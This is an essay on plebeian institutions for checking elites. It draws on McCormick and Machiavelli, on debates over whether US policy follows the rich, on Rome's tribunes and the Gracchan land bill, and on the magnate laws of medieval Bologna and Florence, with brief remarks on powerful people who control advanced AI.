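# Plebeian institutions for checking elites: tribunes, lotteries and popular vetoes

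## What is a plebeian institution, and why would elections not be enough?

A plebeian institution is an office, assembly or veto reserved for people outside the ruling or wealthy elite. The name comes from the plebs, the common citizens of the Roman Republic, who won magistrates of their own to protect them from the nobility. In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), the American political theorist John McCormick proposed a modern version for the United States, a People's Tribunate of fifty-one citizens chosen by lottery, with the wealthy excluded. According to the political theorist Camila Vergara's *Republican Constitutionalism* (2022), the tribunate could strike down one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision each year. It could, for example, stop a tax cut that Congress had passed and the president had signed.

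Sortition is the choice of office-holders by lottery, as the ancient democracies did for most public posts. A tribunate is a body modelled on Rome's tribunes of the plebs, with power to block decisions, bring accusations or refer matters to the people. A veto is narrower than a power to govern, since its holder can stop a decision but cannot replace it with another. These devices rest on an idea of freedom that political theorists call non-domination, by which a person is free when nobody can interfere with them at will, whether or not anybody does. In the usual example, a slave whose kind master never harms them is still unfree, because the master could.

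Democracies already use elections to control the powerful. Whether they need another method depends on how well elections work when the powerful are rich.

### Machiavelli's guardians of liberty

Doubts about this are much older than modern democracy. Niccolò Machiavelli served the Florentine Republic as a secretary and diplomat until it fell in 1512, and later wrote *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius*, a commentary on Livy's history of early Rome. In it he wrote that every republic has two parties, the nobles and the commons. He thought of them as humours, after the fluids that physicians of his day believed a body had to keep in balance. The nobles strongly desire to dominate, while the commons want only not to be dominated. Newly rich families kept joining the nobles, so he did not mean a closed hereditary caste. McCormick argues that the nobles were distinguished above all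 by their wealth and how they used it.

Machiavelli concluded from the two humours that a city should entrust its freedom to whoever least wants to abuse it. He argued that the commons, who do not expect to rule, have less to gain than the nobles from destroying freedom, and will be quicker to stop anyone else who tries.

Machiavelli also set out the contrary case, for trusting nobles to guard liberty. Sparta and Venice did so, and both stayed free for longer than Rome. Giving nobles this role partly satisfies their ambition and keeps a weapon from a restless multitude. Once Rome's tribunes had one plebeian consul, they wanted both consulships, then all the other magistracies, and ended by courting strong men such as the general Marius, whose rise Machiavelli linked to the republic's ruin. He answered that people afraid of losing what they have usually cause more disorder than people who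 want what they lack. Those afraid of loss feel secure only if they are acquiring more, they have the means to acquire it, and their arrogance provokes everyone else. He also thought that Rome's internal conflicts, which produced the tribunate, had done little harm. In the three centuries between the last king and the Gracchi, the reforming tribunes of the late republic, he counted no more than eight or ten citizens banished because of them.

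In the next chapter, however, Machiavelli conceded that a republic content to stay small could copy Venice or Sparta. He finally chose the Roman model because he thought no state could count on staying small, and a state that grows needs a large, armed population, which it must then put up with. Today's plebeian theorists want the guardians without the empire, so they have to rely more on the claim about motives. That claim is shaky as psychology, and Machiavelli himself advised lawgivers to assume that all men are bad when they have free rein. It is more plausible as a claim that the poor, even if no kinder than the rich, have less opportunity to profit from taking over the state.

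### Neutral institutions or class-specific ones

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who led the revival of non-domination as a political ideal, draws on the same tradition but would protect people through institutions that do not distinguish between classes. In the "contestatory" model that Vergara draws from his books, citizens act as the law's authors when they vote and as its editors when they challenge it through public debate, the media and bodies that review what government does. Courts or expert panels do the reviewing, while citizens stay watchful and raise the alarm. The model is attractive because a court open to all can protect a tenant from a landlord and an unpopular minority from a majority, without anyone having to decide who counts as rich.

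The plebeian republicans reply that an institution open to everyone is most useful to those who can afford to use it. Lawsuits, lobbying and campaigns cost money and need organisation, so equal rights of access produce unequal influence. This group includes McCormick, Vergara, Gordon Arlen, Lawrence Hamilton and Jeffrey Green, who starts from the idea that ordinary people are in practice second-class citizens. McCormick argues that a constitution that counts the wealthy as part of "the people" lets them dominate the rest almost anonymously. In a later essay, *Systemic Corruption, Oligarchic Democracy, and Plebeian Republicanism*, Vergara describes how tax, property and campaign-finance law slowly come to favour a few without anyone breaking a rule. She points out that even in Europe, with its welfare states, the richest tenth own almost 62 percent of wealth and the poorer half 2.8 percent.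 These figures show how unequal wealth is, but not how much influence over policy it buys.

Vergara goes further than she needs to when she says that, on Pettit's principles, taxing the rich to empower the majority would be domination. Pettit does not count interference as domination when those affected share control over it, so his principles allow taxes that an equal citizenry has approved, and he has defended public support for people's economic independence. The two camps disagree instead about whether citizens can share control equally while some are vastly richer than others, and whether they need offices closed to the rich.

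Francesco Guicciardini, a Florentine patrician and younger contemporary of Machiavelli, wanted common citizens to choose among the "best" men at elections and generally not to hold office themselves. McCormick argues that this electoral and senatorial model became the template for representative government, while the model with tribunes and popular assemblies dropped out of use.

### What elections select for

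Guicciardini liked elections because they favour prominent people, which is also why they worry plebeian theorists. The French political theorist Bernard Manin gave the modern account of this bias in *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997). Voters have to find one candidate superior to the rest in some respect, so candidates need to stand out. Prominent people attract attention before a campaign begins, and becoming known to a large electorate costs money. Even a fair election, with one vote each, can therefore return people who are richer, better known and better connected than those who chose them, whereas a lottery does not favour such people.

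Manin thought elections were democratic as well as aristocratic, because every citizen has an equal say in choosing and dismissing rulers. Voters also decide which distinguishing qualities to reward, and public funding can reduce the advantage of money. If voters reliably threw out representatives who put the interests of the rich ahead of theirs, it would matter less that the representatives were rich.

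Arlen and Rossi (2020), in *Must Realists Be Pessimists About Democracy?*, doubt that voters can do this reliably. They accept the most pessimistic findings about voting for the sake of argument. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels hold that people mostly vote with the groups they identify with and adopt their party's policies afterwards. Voters who do judge a government's record tend to judge the economy of the last few months. They sometimes punish incumbents for things no government controls. Achen and Bartels contend, for example, that shark attacks in 1916 reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote in New Jersey. Bartels also found that many Americans who wanted to repeal the estate tax wrongly believed that their own taxes would fall. Critics cited by Arlen and Rossi reply, fairly, that group loyalty and policy interest are hard to separate, since creditors, for example,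 want low inflation because they are creditors. Still, if voters can use dismissal only as a rough check, well-organised wealthy interests have room to influence government between elections through lobbying and donations.

### Does policy follow the rich?

In the best-known attempt to measure the result, Martin Gilens collected American survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed change in national policy. He estimated support at different income levels and checked whether each change took place within four years. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page analysed 1,779 of these proposals. When they examined each group separately, its preferences were associated with policy change, with coefficients of 0.64 for citizens at the middle of the income scale, 0.81 for those at the 90th percentile and 0.59 for interest groups. When they put all three groups into one model,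 the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for the middle, too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence.

Wouter Schakel then applied Gilens's approach to the Netherlands, which has low income inequality and a proportional electoral system in which private donations matter little. Arlen and Rossi report that he regarded it as a case where unequal influence was least likely, but still found policy strongly skewed towards richer citizens, a pattern he called "strikingly similar" to the American one. If he is right, campaign money cannot fully explain the skew.

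Critics have since weakened the claim of near-zero influence. Support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles correlates at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error, which makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence by regression. Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data with the same correlations and known coefficients. When he gave the middle group a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it at essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. He also noted that the full model explains less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes, and that changes neither group favoured still happened 23 percent of the time.

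In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data to count how often each group got its way. Majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on about nine in ten proposals. They disagreed on the other 185, according to the figures reported in Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. The middle won 87 of these, or 47 percent, and the affluent won 53 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

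A near-even split is weaker evidence of equality than it looks. Only about a third of all the proposals became policy, and Bashir observes that when the groups disagree, the middle more often prefers the status quo. If contested proposals passed at the general rate regardless of who wanted them, the middle should have won more than half the time. It won slightly less than half, which may mean the rich had somewhat more influence, though 185 cases are too few to be strong evidence either way.

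The most recent challenge is to Gilens's earlier and equally influential analyses. To find out whom politicians obey, Gilens kept only proposals on which the support of two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this step created the result. A reader's comment on a blog post about the article gives a simple example. Suppose 70 percent of the rich and 30 percent of the poor favour one proposal, and the shares are reversed for another. A legislature that weighs both groups equally is equally likely to pass either one. An analyst who looks only at these two proposals will find that the chance of passage does not rise with the poor's support, and will report that the poor have no influence, even though they have half of it in this example.

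In the real data, proposals with more support among the affluent than among the poor also pass more often on average. Pooling them with proposals that have more support among the poor makes policy look more responsive to the affluent, and less responsive to the poor, than it is within either set. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Enns lists Schakel's Dutch study among those with the same problem.

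The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, accepted the technical point but asked Enns whether it changed the political conclusion much. Policies that the affluent favor more than other groups do pass more often, which sounds like what most people meant by the rich getting their way. Enns answered that legislators cannot see such gaps between groups, so they cannot act on them and something else must produce the pattern. He does not claim to have shown equal influence, and he thinks Gilens's data cannot settle the question. He does find that policy moves with the opinion of the public as a whole, even after he accounts for interest groups.

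Both sides agree that the "affluent" in these studies are not oligarchs, a limitation that matters more for plebeian institutions than the statistics do. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to that of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires wielded much of the influence they had detected, but surveys of the general public include too few such people to test this. Arlen and Rossi reserve the word oligarch for people who can use massive personal wealth at their discretion in public affairs. They cite an estimate by Jeffrey Winters and Page that the average member of the Forbes 400 has about 22,000 times the material power of an average American. The estimate describes resources, and Arlen and Rossi admit that the model behind it is highly speculative.

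A change in the law provides better evidence. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision freed corporations and unions to spend without limit on independent political campaigning. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) find, in a working paper, that the share of electoral giving from the top 1 percent of donors then grew 2.7 times. They also find that legislators' votes moved towards the preferences of the wealthy and away from those of the less affluent, especially on fiscal bills and on bills that divided the income groups. Much else changed in American politics after 2010, which weakens this before-and-after comparison, but it does not depend on separating two groups who nearly always agree.

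Ordinary voters probably do influence policy. The case for plebeian institutions can still hold, but it depends on the very rich having a further route to influence that elections leave open, which is plausible but only partly measured. The doubt about who counts as "affluent" also matters for design, because a tribunate that barred the richest tenth would bar the two teachers as well as the billionaires.

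People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. McCormick complains that the framers of modern constitutions guarded against officials and the propertyless majority, but hardly at all against powerful private citizens. A small number of people, many of them in private companies, may come to decide how to train, secure, use or withhold the most capable AI systems. They could gain power over others' work, information and safety without standing for office, and voters who objected could not remove them. Rome's nobles needed the plebs to fill the army, but people in command of very capable machines might not need anyone in the same way.

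## What could Rome's tribunes do to the nobility?

The plebeians gained their tribunes in the early fifth century BC, by tradition after walking out of the city in 494 and refusing to return without a settlement. They wanted someone to protect individual citizens from the consuls, the two magistrates elected each year to govern Rome and lead its armies. Two centuries later, tribunes could also stop most public business and propose laws that bound the nobles.

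### The office and its powers

Only plebeians could become tribunes, but plebeians could be rich, since the term covered anyone born outside a small group of old families, the patricians. Matsusaka (2025), in *The Democratic Institutions of the Roman Republic*, points out that the plebeians of the late republic included Crassus, the richest man in Rome, and the general Pompey. From 342 BC the Romans reserved at least one consulship a year for a plebeian, and the leading plebeian and patrician families came to form a single nobility. Tiberius Gracchus, tribune in 133 BC, was the son of a man who had twice been consul and the grandson of the general who defeated Hannibal. McCormick (2010), in *Greater, more honorable and more useful to the republic*, presents the tribunes as class-specific magistrates. By the late republic, that describes their purpose better than their membership. His own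 proposed tribunate would be stricter than the Roman one because it would exclude the wealthy.

Voters elected ten tribunes to one-year terms, and by custom a tribune did not serve two years in a row. They voted by tribe, a voting district rather than a kin group. From 241 BC there were 35 tribes with one vote each, so 18 tribes decided an election or a law. Residents of the city of Rome shared only four tribes, which gave farmers' votes more weight if they could travel to Rome to cast them.

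Tribunes drew their strength from sacrosanctity, a religious and legal rule that nobody, not even a magistrate, could lay hands on them. They commanded no troops, but anyone who broke the rule became an outlaw whom any plebeian could kill. If a praetor, one of the magistrates who ran the courts, sent officers to jail a citizen, a tribune could protect the citizen by stepping between them. The officers could not push past him without breaking the rule.

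In time a spoken objection was enough, and the tribunes' power to rescue individuals grew into a general veto, which the Romans called *intercessio*. A tribune could block a magistrate's order or proposed law, a Senate decree or even a Senate meeting. He could not annul a law once an assembly had passed it. The Senate consisted of about 300 former magistrates who sat for life and managed public money and foreign policy by decree, so tribunes could block most of what the nobility did in government. They could also make arrests, and in 138 BC they imprisoned the consuls for drafting soldiers too aggressively.

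Tribunes summoned and led the plebeian assembly, which was the tribal assembly without the few patricians. In 287 BC, by Lily Ross Taylor's dating (1962), the lex Hortensia made the assembly's resolutions, called plebiscites, binding on all Romans, patricians included, and they no longer needed the Senate's consent. A tribune had to publish his bill weeks before the vote and present it at public meetings. Voters could only accept or reject a bill, and only tribunes, consuls and praetors could propose one, so a tribune had great control over what the people decided.

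Tribunes could also prosecute nobles before the people. The tribal assembly judged offences against the state that carried a fine. Capital charges such as treason went to the centuriate assembly, which grouped citizens mainly by wealth. There the cavalry and the richest class held 88 of the 193 votes, nine short of a majority, so a noble on trial for his life faced a much friendlier court than one facing a fine.

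A tribune had to be present to use any of these powers, even after words had replaced physical obstruction, so a citizen whom no tribune reached in time got no help. Formally, the veto applied only within the city boundary, though Matsusaka thinks tribunes sometimes used it further out. A consul on campaign had almost unlimited authority over his soldiers, most of them plebeians. Within the city, any one tribune could use the veto on his own, even against the other nine.

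### The land bill of 133 BC

Tiberius Gracchus came up against this last rule when he tried to redistribute public land. Rome owned much land taken from defeated enemies, and rich men had occupied far more of it than the old limit of 500 iugera (about 125 hectares) each. He proposed to enforce the limit and give the surplus to poor citizens. The fullest accounts, Appian's *Civil Wars* and Plutarch's *Life of Tiberius Gracchus, 1–21*, were written in Greek more than two centuries later.

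The landholders did not expect to win the vote, so they turned to Marcus Octavius, another tribune and a friend of Gracchus. Appian describes how Octavius's veto worked. A clerk had to read the bill aloud before the assembly could vote, and Octavius ordered him to keep silent. Gracchus adjourned until the next day, when he brought guards and ordered the clerk, with threats, to read. The clerk began but stopped when Octavius objected again, so the assembly could not vote, however many people in the crowd wanted to.

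Plutarch adds that Gracchus retaliated with his own powers as tribune. He forbade the other magistrates to do any public business until the vote, and sealed the temple that housed the treasury. He also offered to compensate Octavius, who held public land, with his own money. When the Senate failed to settle the dispute, Gracchus asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office. Seventeen tribes voted for removal. Gracchus paused before the eighteenth and begged his colleague to give way, but Octavius refused and lost his post. The assembly then passed the land law and put Gracchus, his brother and his father-in-law in charge of carrying it out.

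The landholders had needed only one tribune out of ten. If each tribune, independently, had a one-in-ten chance of taking their side, they would have found at least one ally in about 65 percent of years. Adding more tribunes would have made a blocked bill more likely. The same arithmetic helped a citizen who was about to go to jail, because he too needed only one willing tribune. A veto that any single holder can use therefore protects individuals from officials but also makes it hard to pass reforms opposed by people who profit from existing arrangements. The Romans could have separated these uses, for example by letting any tribune rescue a citizen but requiring a majority of the ten to stop a bill.

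Gracchus chose to remove the man instead, and this upset many of his own supporters. In the speech that Plutarch gives him, he argued that a tribune who burned the naval arsenal would be a bad tribune, but one who took away the people's vote would be no tribune at all. Titus Annius, an opponent, had already asked him whether he would depose a second tribune if Annius appealed to that tribune for protection and this angered Gracchus. Plutarch reports that Gracchus had no reply. Gracchus had the better case about the land bill, but Annius had identified a problem with deposing tribunes. If the assembly can dismiss a tribune for his veto, the veto protects nobody whom the majority dislikes. But one man whom the rich have won over can defeat the people who elected him if they have no power to dismiss him.

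The nobles still controlled the money. Publius Nasica, a large holder of public land, carried a motion in the Senate to refuse Gracchus the usual official tent and give him a tiny daily allowance. When the king of Pergamum left his kingdom to Rome, Gracchus proposed to spend the royal treasure on equipping the new farmers, which intruded on the Senate's control of finance. He then broke with custom and stood for a second term because he was afraid of what would happen once he was a private citizen.

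Fighting broke out at the election. According to Plutarch, the consul refused to kill any citizen without a trial, so Nasica led a crowd of senators and their attendants against Gracchus with clubs and broken benches. They killed him and more than 300 others. Plutarch says a fellow tribune struck the first blow. The senators chose to ignore the sacrosanctity that had protected tribunes from officers who respected the rule.

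After Gracchus's death, the Senate let the distribution of land under his law continue, and voters chose his replacement on the commission. Appian describes years of lawsuits over lost deeds and uncertain boundaries. In 129 BC the Senate transferred the disputes from the commissioners to a consul, who found the work difficult and left for a war in Illyria. Nobody brought cases to the commissioners anymore, so they had nothing to do. The tribunes' assembly could pass a law over the nobles' objections, but it could not supervise the people who applied the law.

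### Machiavelli on fear and accusation

Machiavelli argued that the tribunes replaced fear as a check on the nobles. After the Romans expelled their last king, Tarquin, the nobles treated the commons well because they worried that the commons might help him return. Once the Tarquins were no longer a threat, the nobles became abusive, and Rome needed tribunes to restrain them. On this view, the powerful may behave well only while they feel threatened, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of good character.

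Machiavelli thought the power to accuse was the most useful one a guardian of liberty could have. In a chapter of the *Discourses* headed *That to preserve liberty in a state there must exist the right to accuse*, he gives two reasons. Fear of a trial deters people from plotting against the state, and a lawful trial gives public anger a legal outlet. His example is Coriolanus, a noble who during a famine urged the Senate to withhold grain until the plebeians gave up their tribunes. A crowd would have killed him as he left the Senate house, but the tribunes summoned him to answer a formal charge. Machiavelli argued that a lynching would have frightened other nobles into arming themselves, and that fighting between armed factions would have ruined the city. He thought even an unjust conviction does less harm than a lynching, because it comes from a public authority with known limits.

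Florence had no such procedure. Opponents of the leading citizen Francesco Valori had no legal way to challenge him, so they used violence, which hurt other nobles as well. Machiavelli also blamed this gap for the fall of Piero Soderini, whose enemies called in a Spanish army. Soderini was the head of the republic Machiavelli had served. Machiavelli wrote that a court of eight was no use against a powerful man because "a few will always do the will of a few." In the next chapter he contrasted calumny, which can be spread without proof, with accusation, which has to be argued in front of judges. His example was Manlius Capitolinus, who envied the honours that Rome had given to the general Camillus.

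Machiavelli's remark about small courts also counts against the tribunes' veto. Many people decide a public trial, whereas a single tribune could use the veto, and Octavius gave way to a few rich men. Machiavelli seems to have seen the danger. In a later chapter heading he warns that no council or magistrate should be able to halt a city's government, which both Octavius and Gracchus did. In another he blames the agrarian law for great harm to Rome, because it was retroactive and went against old custom. His case for public accusation is stronger than his case for the veto, though it rests on the less reliable story of Coriolanus, which Livy wrote more than four centuries after the supposed events. Matsusaka notes that historians can question even the walkout of 494.

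Cicero, who had reason to dislike tribunes, also saw the office as an outlet for anger. Machiavelli wanted that outlet to frighten nobles into obeying the law, but Cicero valued it for keeping the plebeians quiet. *The tribunate of the plebs as a magistracy of crisis* (Russell 2015) examines Cicero's dialogue *On the Laws*, in which his brother Quintus calls the office "born in sedition and for sedition". The character named Cicero defends it, arguing that each tribune will be more moderate than a crowd because he has his own safety and reputation to consider. He adds that the plebeians will think themselves the equals of their leaders while still yielding to them.

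### Did the people have any power to use?

Whether the tribunes threatened the nobility also depends on how far ordinary voters controlled the assembly. Early in the twentieth century the historian Matthias Gelzer argued that they hardly did, because a few noble families ran Rome through patronage. Rich men protected poorer clients in court and received their political support in return. Fergus Millar, the best-known critic of this view, called it an illusion that the evidence had disproved. Matsusaka agrees with Millar and lists laws that voters passed against the wishes of leading nobles, such as a ban in 218 BC on senators owning seagoing ships that could carry trade and a law in 119 BC protecting the secrecy of the ballot. He also cites a study of 364 consuls between 249 and 50 BC, which found that 35 percent had no consul among their ancestors in the previous three generations. The nobility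 was therefore not a closed caste, but nearly two thirds of the consuls came from families that had recently held the office.

Mouritsen (2017), in *Leaders and Masses in the Roman Republic*, doubts that the assemblies expressed what the people wanted. He estimates that the old meeting place held about 3,900 voters. The Forum was larger, but he thinks that even 10,000 could not have finished voting there in the time available. Millar put the electorate of the late republic at about 900,000, so a turnout of 10,000 would have been little more than 1 percent. Those who came almost always voted yes. Leaving aside some doubtful early cases, Mouritsen finds five or six rejected bills, all between 209 and 104 BC. One was a proposal to declare war on Macedon, which the voters approved after a consul lectured them and made them vote again.

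Millar's side can reply that politicians tested their bills at public meetings and dropped the unpopular ones. Mouritsen answers that whoever called a meeting chose the speakers, that the audience could only shout, and that a different crowd might turn up for the vote. He is probably right that the meetings were a poor measure of public opinion. But his count of rejected bills is weak evidence of how much the nobles had to fear from the assembly, since they lost in 133 BC because the voters said yes. An assembly that approves nearly everything is safe for an elite only while the elite controls the proposals, and a tribune could bring one that the nobles hated.

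This makes the tribunes' own loyalties more important than the voters' independence. According to Taylor, the general view was that between 287 and 133 BC most tribunes worked with the Senate and helped it govern. The arrest of the consuls in 138 shows that they did not always do so. The Greek historian Polybius, who lived in Rome in the mid-second century BC, wrote that the Senate feared the masses and could not ignore the assembly. He is the best witness on this point because he could watch the system at work.

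The evidence for particular events is worse. Plutarch and Appian agree that Octavius blocked the bill, that the assembly removed him and that senators killed Gracchus. They disagree even on the name of the tribune who replaced Octavius, and on whether a crowd attacked Octavius or he slipped away unnoticed. The ancient summary of Livy's lost books, *Periochae 56-60*, puts the land limit at 1,000 iugera and says that Gracchus acted in a rage. Later writers could not easily have checked details such as Octavius's tears, or his glance at the watching landowners before he refused for the last time.

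Russell is also wary of the larger story that a series of reckless tribunes destroyed the republic. Appian knew how the republic had ended and arranged his history to lead up to it. Cicero often called any opposition to the elite sedition, and his view of the office had soured after he clashed with the tribune Clodius. Many tribunes in the republic's last century finished their terms without a constitutional crisis, and ancient writers had less reason to mention them. It is fairly certain that the nobles lost votes, and sometimes land, to the tribunes. No one knows how often consuls gave up plans because a tribune might object, although this may have been the office's largest effect.

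## How did Italian communes shut out their magnates?

Rome's plebeians won offices of their own but left the nobles in theirs. In the thirteenth century, citizens of several Italian communes, the self-governing cities of the north and centre, barred families they considered too powerful from the highest offices. They listed these families, who became known as magnates, and made them post money as a guarantee of good behaviour. The citizens who drew up the lists called themselves the popolo, or people, though most were merchants, notaries, shopkeepers and master craftsmen.

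### The popolo and the great families

Great families often lived close together, kept armed followers and took revenge for injuries to their relatives. They also built tall private towers, including more than three hundred in Rome. Dean (2000), in *The Towns of Italy in the Later Middle Ages*, notes that historians disagree about how much military use the towers had, but the towers displayed a family's power to the whole neighbourhood. Many families also had castles in the countryside and could cut off the city's food and water when the popolo challenged them.

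A shopkeeper beaten or robbed by a magnate family could go to court, but he and his witnesses then had to go on living near the attacker's relatives. Remigio de' Girolami, a Dominican preacher in Florence, reported that the artisans said the great devoured them, while the great said the artisans wanted to dominate and were bringing shame on the city.

The popolo organised through trade guilds and through armed companies, mostly of neighbours, such as Bologna's Dragons and Leopards. Company members swore to defend one another and came out with weapons when the bell rang. From about 1250 the popolo in many cities gained a permanent share of government, with its own committee of elders and its own captain of the people. The captain worked alongside the podestà, an outsider whom the commune hired for a short term as chief magistrate and judge.

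In Piacenza in 1250, the podestà, who came from Parma, let Parma buy up local grain during a shortage. Antolino Saviagata gathered twenty or thirty leaders of the popular societies in a church to protest, and the podestà arrested him. The societies took up arms and marched on the podestà, who let Antolino go. Within days they had written statutes and elected a leader, Uberto de Iniquitate. But Uberto was a magnate, and they soon extended his term from one year to five, with his son to succeed him. Antolino turned against the new regime, which tortured and expelled him. Dean warns that local nobles led the popolo in many cities, so the conflict did not always divide nobles from commoners.

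The popolo did not include everyone who was not a magnate. When King Robert of Naples settled a dispute over city offices in 1339, he had to specify that by popolo he meant the richer commoners, the *popolo grasso* ("fat people"), and not the artisans and the *popolo minuto* ("little people").

### Bologna's sacred ordinances

Bologna's popolo moved against the magnates after it had driven out many of its enemies. In 1274 it expelled the Lambertazzi, the faction that supported the Holy Roman emperors, along with 12,000 people, according to one chronicle. *Studying Corruption in a Late Medieval Commune* (2023) places the height of the popolo's power at the time of the city's statutes of 1288. Those statutes included the Sacred Ordinances, which the popolo had first issued in 1282. The name may echo the "sacred laws" with which Rome's plebeians protected their tribunes, since Bologna's lawyers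 could have read about them in Justinian's *Digest*.

The ordinances, which Dean translates, made it much easier to convict a magnate. If a magnate attacked a member of the popolo, the podestà had to accept the word of the victim, or of his heirs if he had died, about the injury and who had caused it. The fine was 1,000 lire for a disabling injury, 500 for another wound and 300 for a blow that drew no blood. For comparison, Parma in 1286 required new citizens to own a house worth at least 100 lire, although the value of a lira varied between cities. A magnate who sheltered the attacker had three days to hand him over before the podestà demolished the house. Until the podestà had punished a killing, wounding or kidnapping, he could try no other case and members of the popolo had to keep their shops shut, which gave the whole city a reason to press for a quick result.

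Another clause required each of 83 named men to guarantee at least 1,000 lire for the good behaviour of himself and his father, sons, brothers and nephews. Its purpose was to let "rapacious wolves" and "mild lambs" walk at an equal pace. The popolo also cancelled feudal obligations that nobles had imposed on peasants since 1274, which reduced the nobles' income and supply of followers. To stop sham guild membership, the popolo barred from office anyone who had joined a craft guild since 1274 without practising the craft.

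Treating an accusation as proof helped victims whose neighbours were too frightened to testify, but it also gave any member of the popolo a way to ruin a personal enemy. The Franciscan chronicler Salimbene reports that the popolo completely destroyed the sons of Niccolò Bazalieri under these laws, and that knights moved to the countryside out of fear. Salimbene favoured the knights, who he thought preserved the world while commoners and peasants destroyed it. A podestà was also usually a nobleman. Corso Donati, who held the office in Bologna in 1283 and 1288, came from a family that Florence would soon list among its magnates.

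### The Ordinances of Justice

Florence created a government of guildsmen in 1282. Its priors, three at first and later six, served for two months and lived together in secure lodgings at public expense. But magnates who belonged to a guild could still become priors. In January 1293 a more radical regime passed the Ordinances of Justice, which excluded them. The regime's best-known leader was Giano della Bella, a man of noble birth who belonged to the Calimala, the rich guild of cloth merchants.

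The city already had a rule, dating from 1286, for identifying magnates. A family counted as magnate if one of its members was a knight or had been one in the previous twenty years, or if public opinion considered the family powerful, noble or magnate. Knighthood was easy to prove because families celebrated it with an expensive public ceremony. Reputation was a much vaguer test, but it covered powerful families that had no recent knight. By 1295 the lists held some seventy families in the city and about as many in the countryside. Magnate status came from lineage, so a family's poor cousins were listed along with its head.

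Men of magnate families had to post a surety of 2,000 lire, twice the sum required in Bologna. A magnate who killed a popolano (a member of the popolo) faced death and the destruction of his property, and if he fled, his relatives had to pay. For lesser offences he faced heavier penalties than a popolano would. Two witnesses who testified that public opinion held him guilty were enough to convict him. He could no longer be a prior, but could still serve the commune as an ambassador or military commander.

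The popolo made a new officer, the Standard-bearer of Justice, responsible for enforcement, and he had a thousand foot soldiers. He outranked every other magistrate and had to be a guild member in good standing, according to Sepoltuario's *Gonfaloniere di Giustizia (Standard-bearer of Justice)*, an entry in an online reference work on medieval Florence. The merchant Dino Compagni held the office in 1293 and demolished the Galigai family's houses after one of its members killed a popolano in France. In his chronicle, he complained that people called standard-bearers cruel for following the law and cowardly for leaving part of a house standing. He wrote that many distorted justice because they were afraid of the people.

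In 1306 Florence added a special judge, the Executor of the Ordinances of Justice, who had to come from outside Tuscany and could be neither a trained lawyer nor a knight. People who were afraid to accuse a magnate openly could drop an unsigned denunciation in a box. The court investigated if the denunciation named the crime, date, place and witnesses.

Two cases from the 1340s show how hard it was to make this work. Andrea, a notary in the village of Latera, north-east of Florence, denounced Bartolomeo Pulci, whose magnate family owned land there. He claimed that Pulci and his followers had attacked him and his brothers in the village square, and he named twelve witnesses. By March 1344 the court was prosecuting Andrea for a false denunciation. Nobody would stand surety for him, and he confessed and went to prison. In the other case, somebody reported that the Pulci had assaulted a local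 lawyer. The lawyer denied it, and the court prosecuted the witnesses who had said it was true. We can't tell from the surviving documents whether neighbours were using the law to harm the Pulci or the Pulci could still frighten everyone around them.

The Executor's registers also cannot show how violent the magnates were compared with everyone else. His job was to pursue magnates, so the registers would be full of magnates' crimes even if popolani were just as violent. The registers begin only in 1343, because the Florentines destroyed the earlier ones after expelling the duke of Athens, who had briefly ruled the city. So nobody can count the magnates the court convicted in its first decades, when the laws were new.

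### Leaving the list

Giano della Bella's influence lasted two years. In January 1295 the podestà acquitted Corso Donati of killing a man in a fight. An angry crowd went to Giano for justice and rioted when he sent them away. His enemies blamed him for the riot and drove him into exile.

That July the Florentines softened the Ordinances. A conviction on public opinion now required three witnesses instead of two, and a man could hold office without practising a trade if he had enrolled in a guild. The second change did not help listed magnates, but it helped men of old or landed families that were not on the list. The poet Dante joined the guild of physicians and apothecaries and became a prior in 1300. Bologna had tried to stop men from joining guilds whose trades they did not practise.

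Listed families could escape the restrictions only if the commune reclassified them as popolani, and it often expected them to give up their old identity. Machiavelli's *Florentine Histories* (translated 1988) describes nobles who changed their coats of arms and family names to look like men of the people. Some of the Tornaquinci became the Tornabuoni, the family of Lorenzo de' Medici's mother. Lorenzo was Florence's unofficial ruler in the later fifteenth century. A new name did not reduce a family's wealth or connections, but if the family also gave up its feuds and armed followers, the law had achieved part of its purpose.

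The importance of reclassifying these families depends on what had made them dangerous. In 1899 the historian Gaetano Salvemini presented the conflict as a class struggle between landowners and merchants. Nicola Ottokar replied in 1926 that leading families on both sides owned land and traded. Carol Lansing, in *The Florentine Magnates*, also rejects an economic definition. She argues that a culture of private military force, knighthood and faction set the magnates apart, and that they had built their power by sharing forts, alliances and church rights within the family.

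The names on the list support Ottokar and Lansing better than Salvemini. One of the first three priors in 1282 was Bartolo de' Bardi, whose banking family was later listed. The Peruzzi, who ran a rival bank, were not, although Dean mentions their cluster of houses as an example of the fortress-like enclaves where great families lived. Wealth alone therefore cannot explain who was a magnate. The popolo was trying to stop private violence, and its richest members did not want to exclude themselves.

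Who was listed as a magnate also depended on politics. In a review of Sarah Blanshei's study of Bologna, which draws on a database of more than 18,000 office-holders, Ascheri (2011) explains that magnate status there was not the same as nobility. The city assigned it from time to time as political needs changed, and some leaders of the popolo came from old families that never received it. From the 1290s people could anonymously denounce a man as a magnate, and courts then examined his ancestry and way of life. Florence sometimes declared popolani magnates as a punishment. A test of reputation is harder to avoid than a fixed test such as knighthood, but easier for whoever controls the government to use against rivals. Anyone who tried to list the people who control advanced AI would face the same choice between tests.

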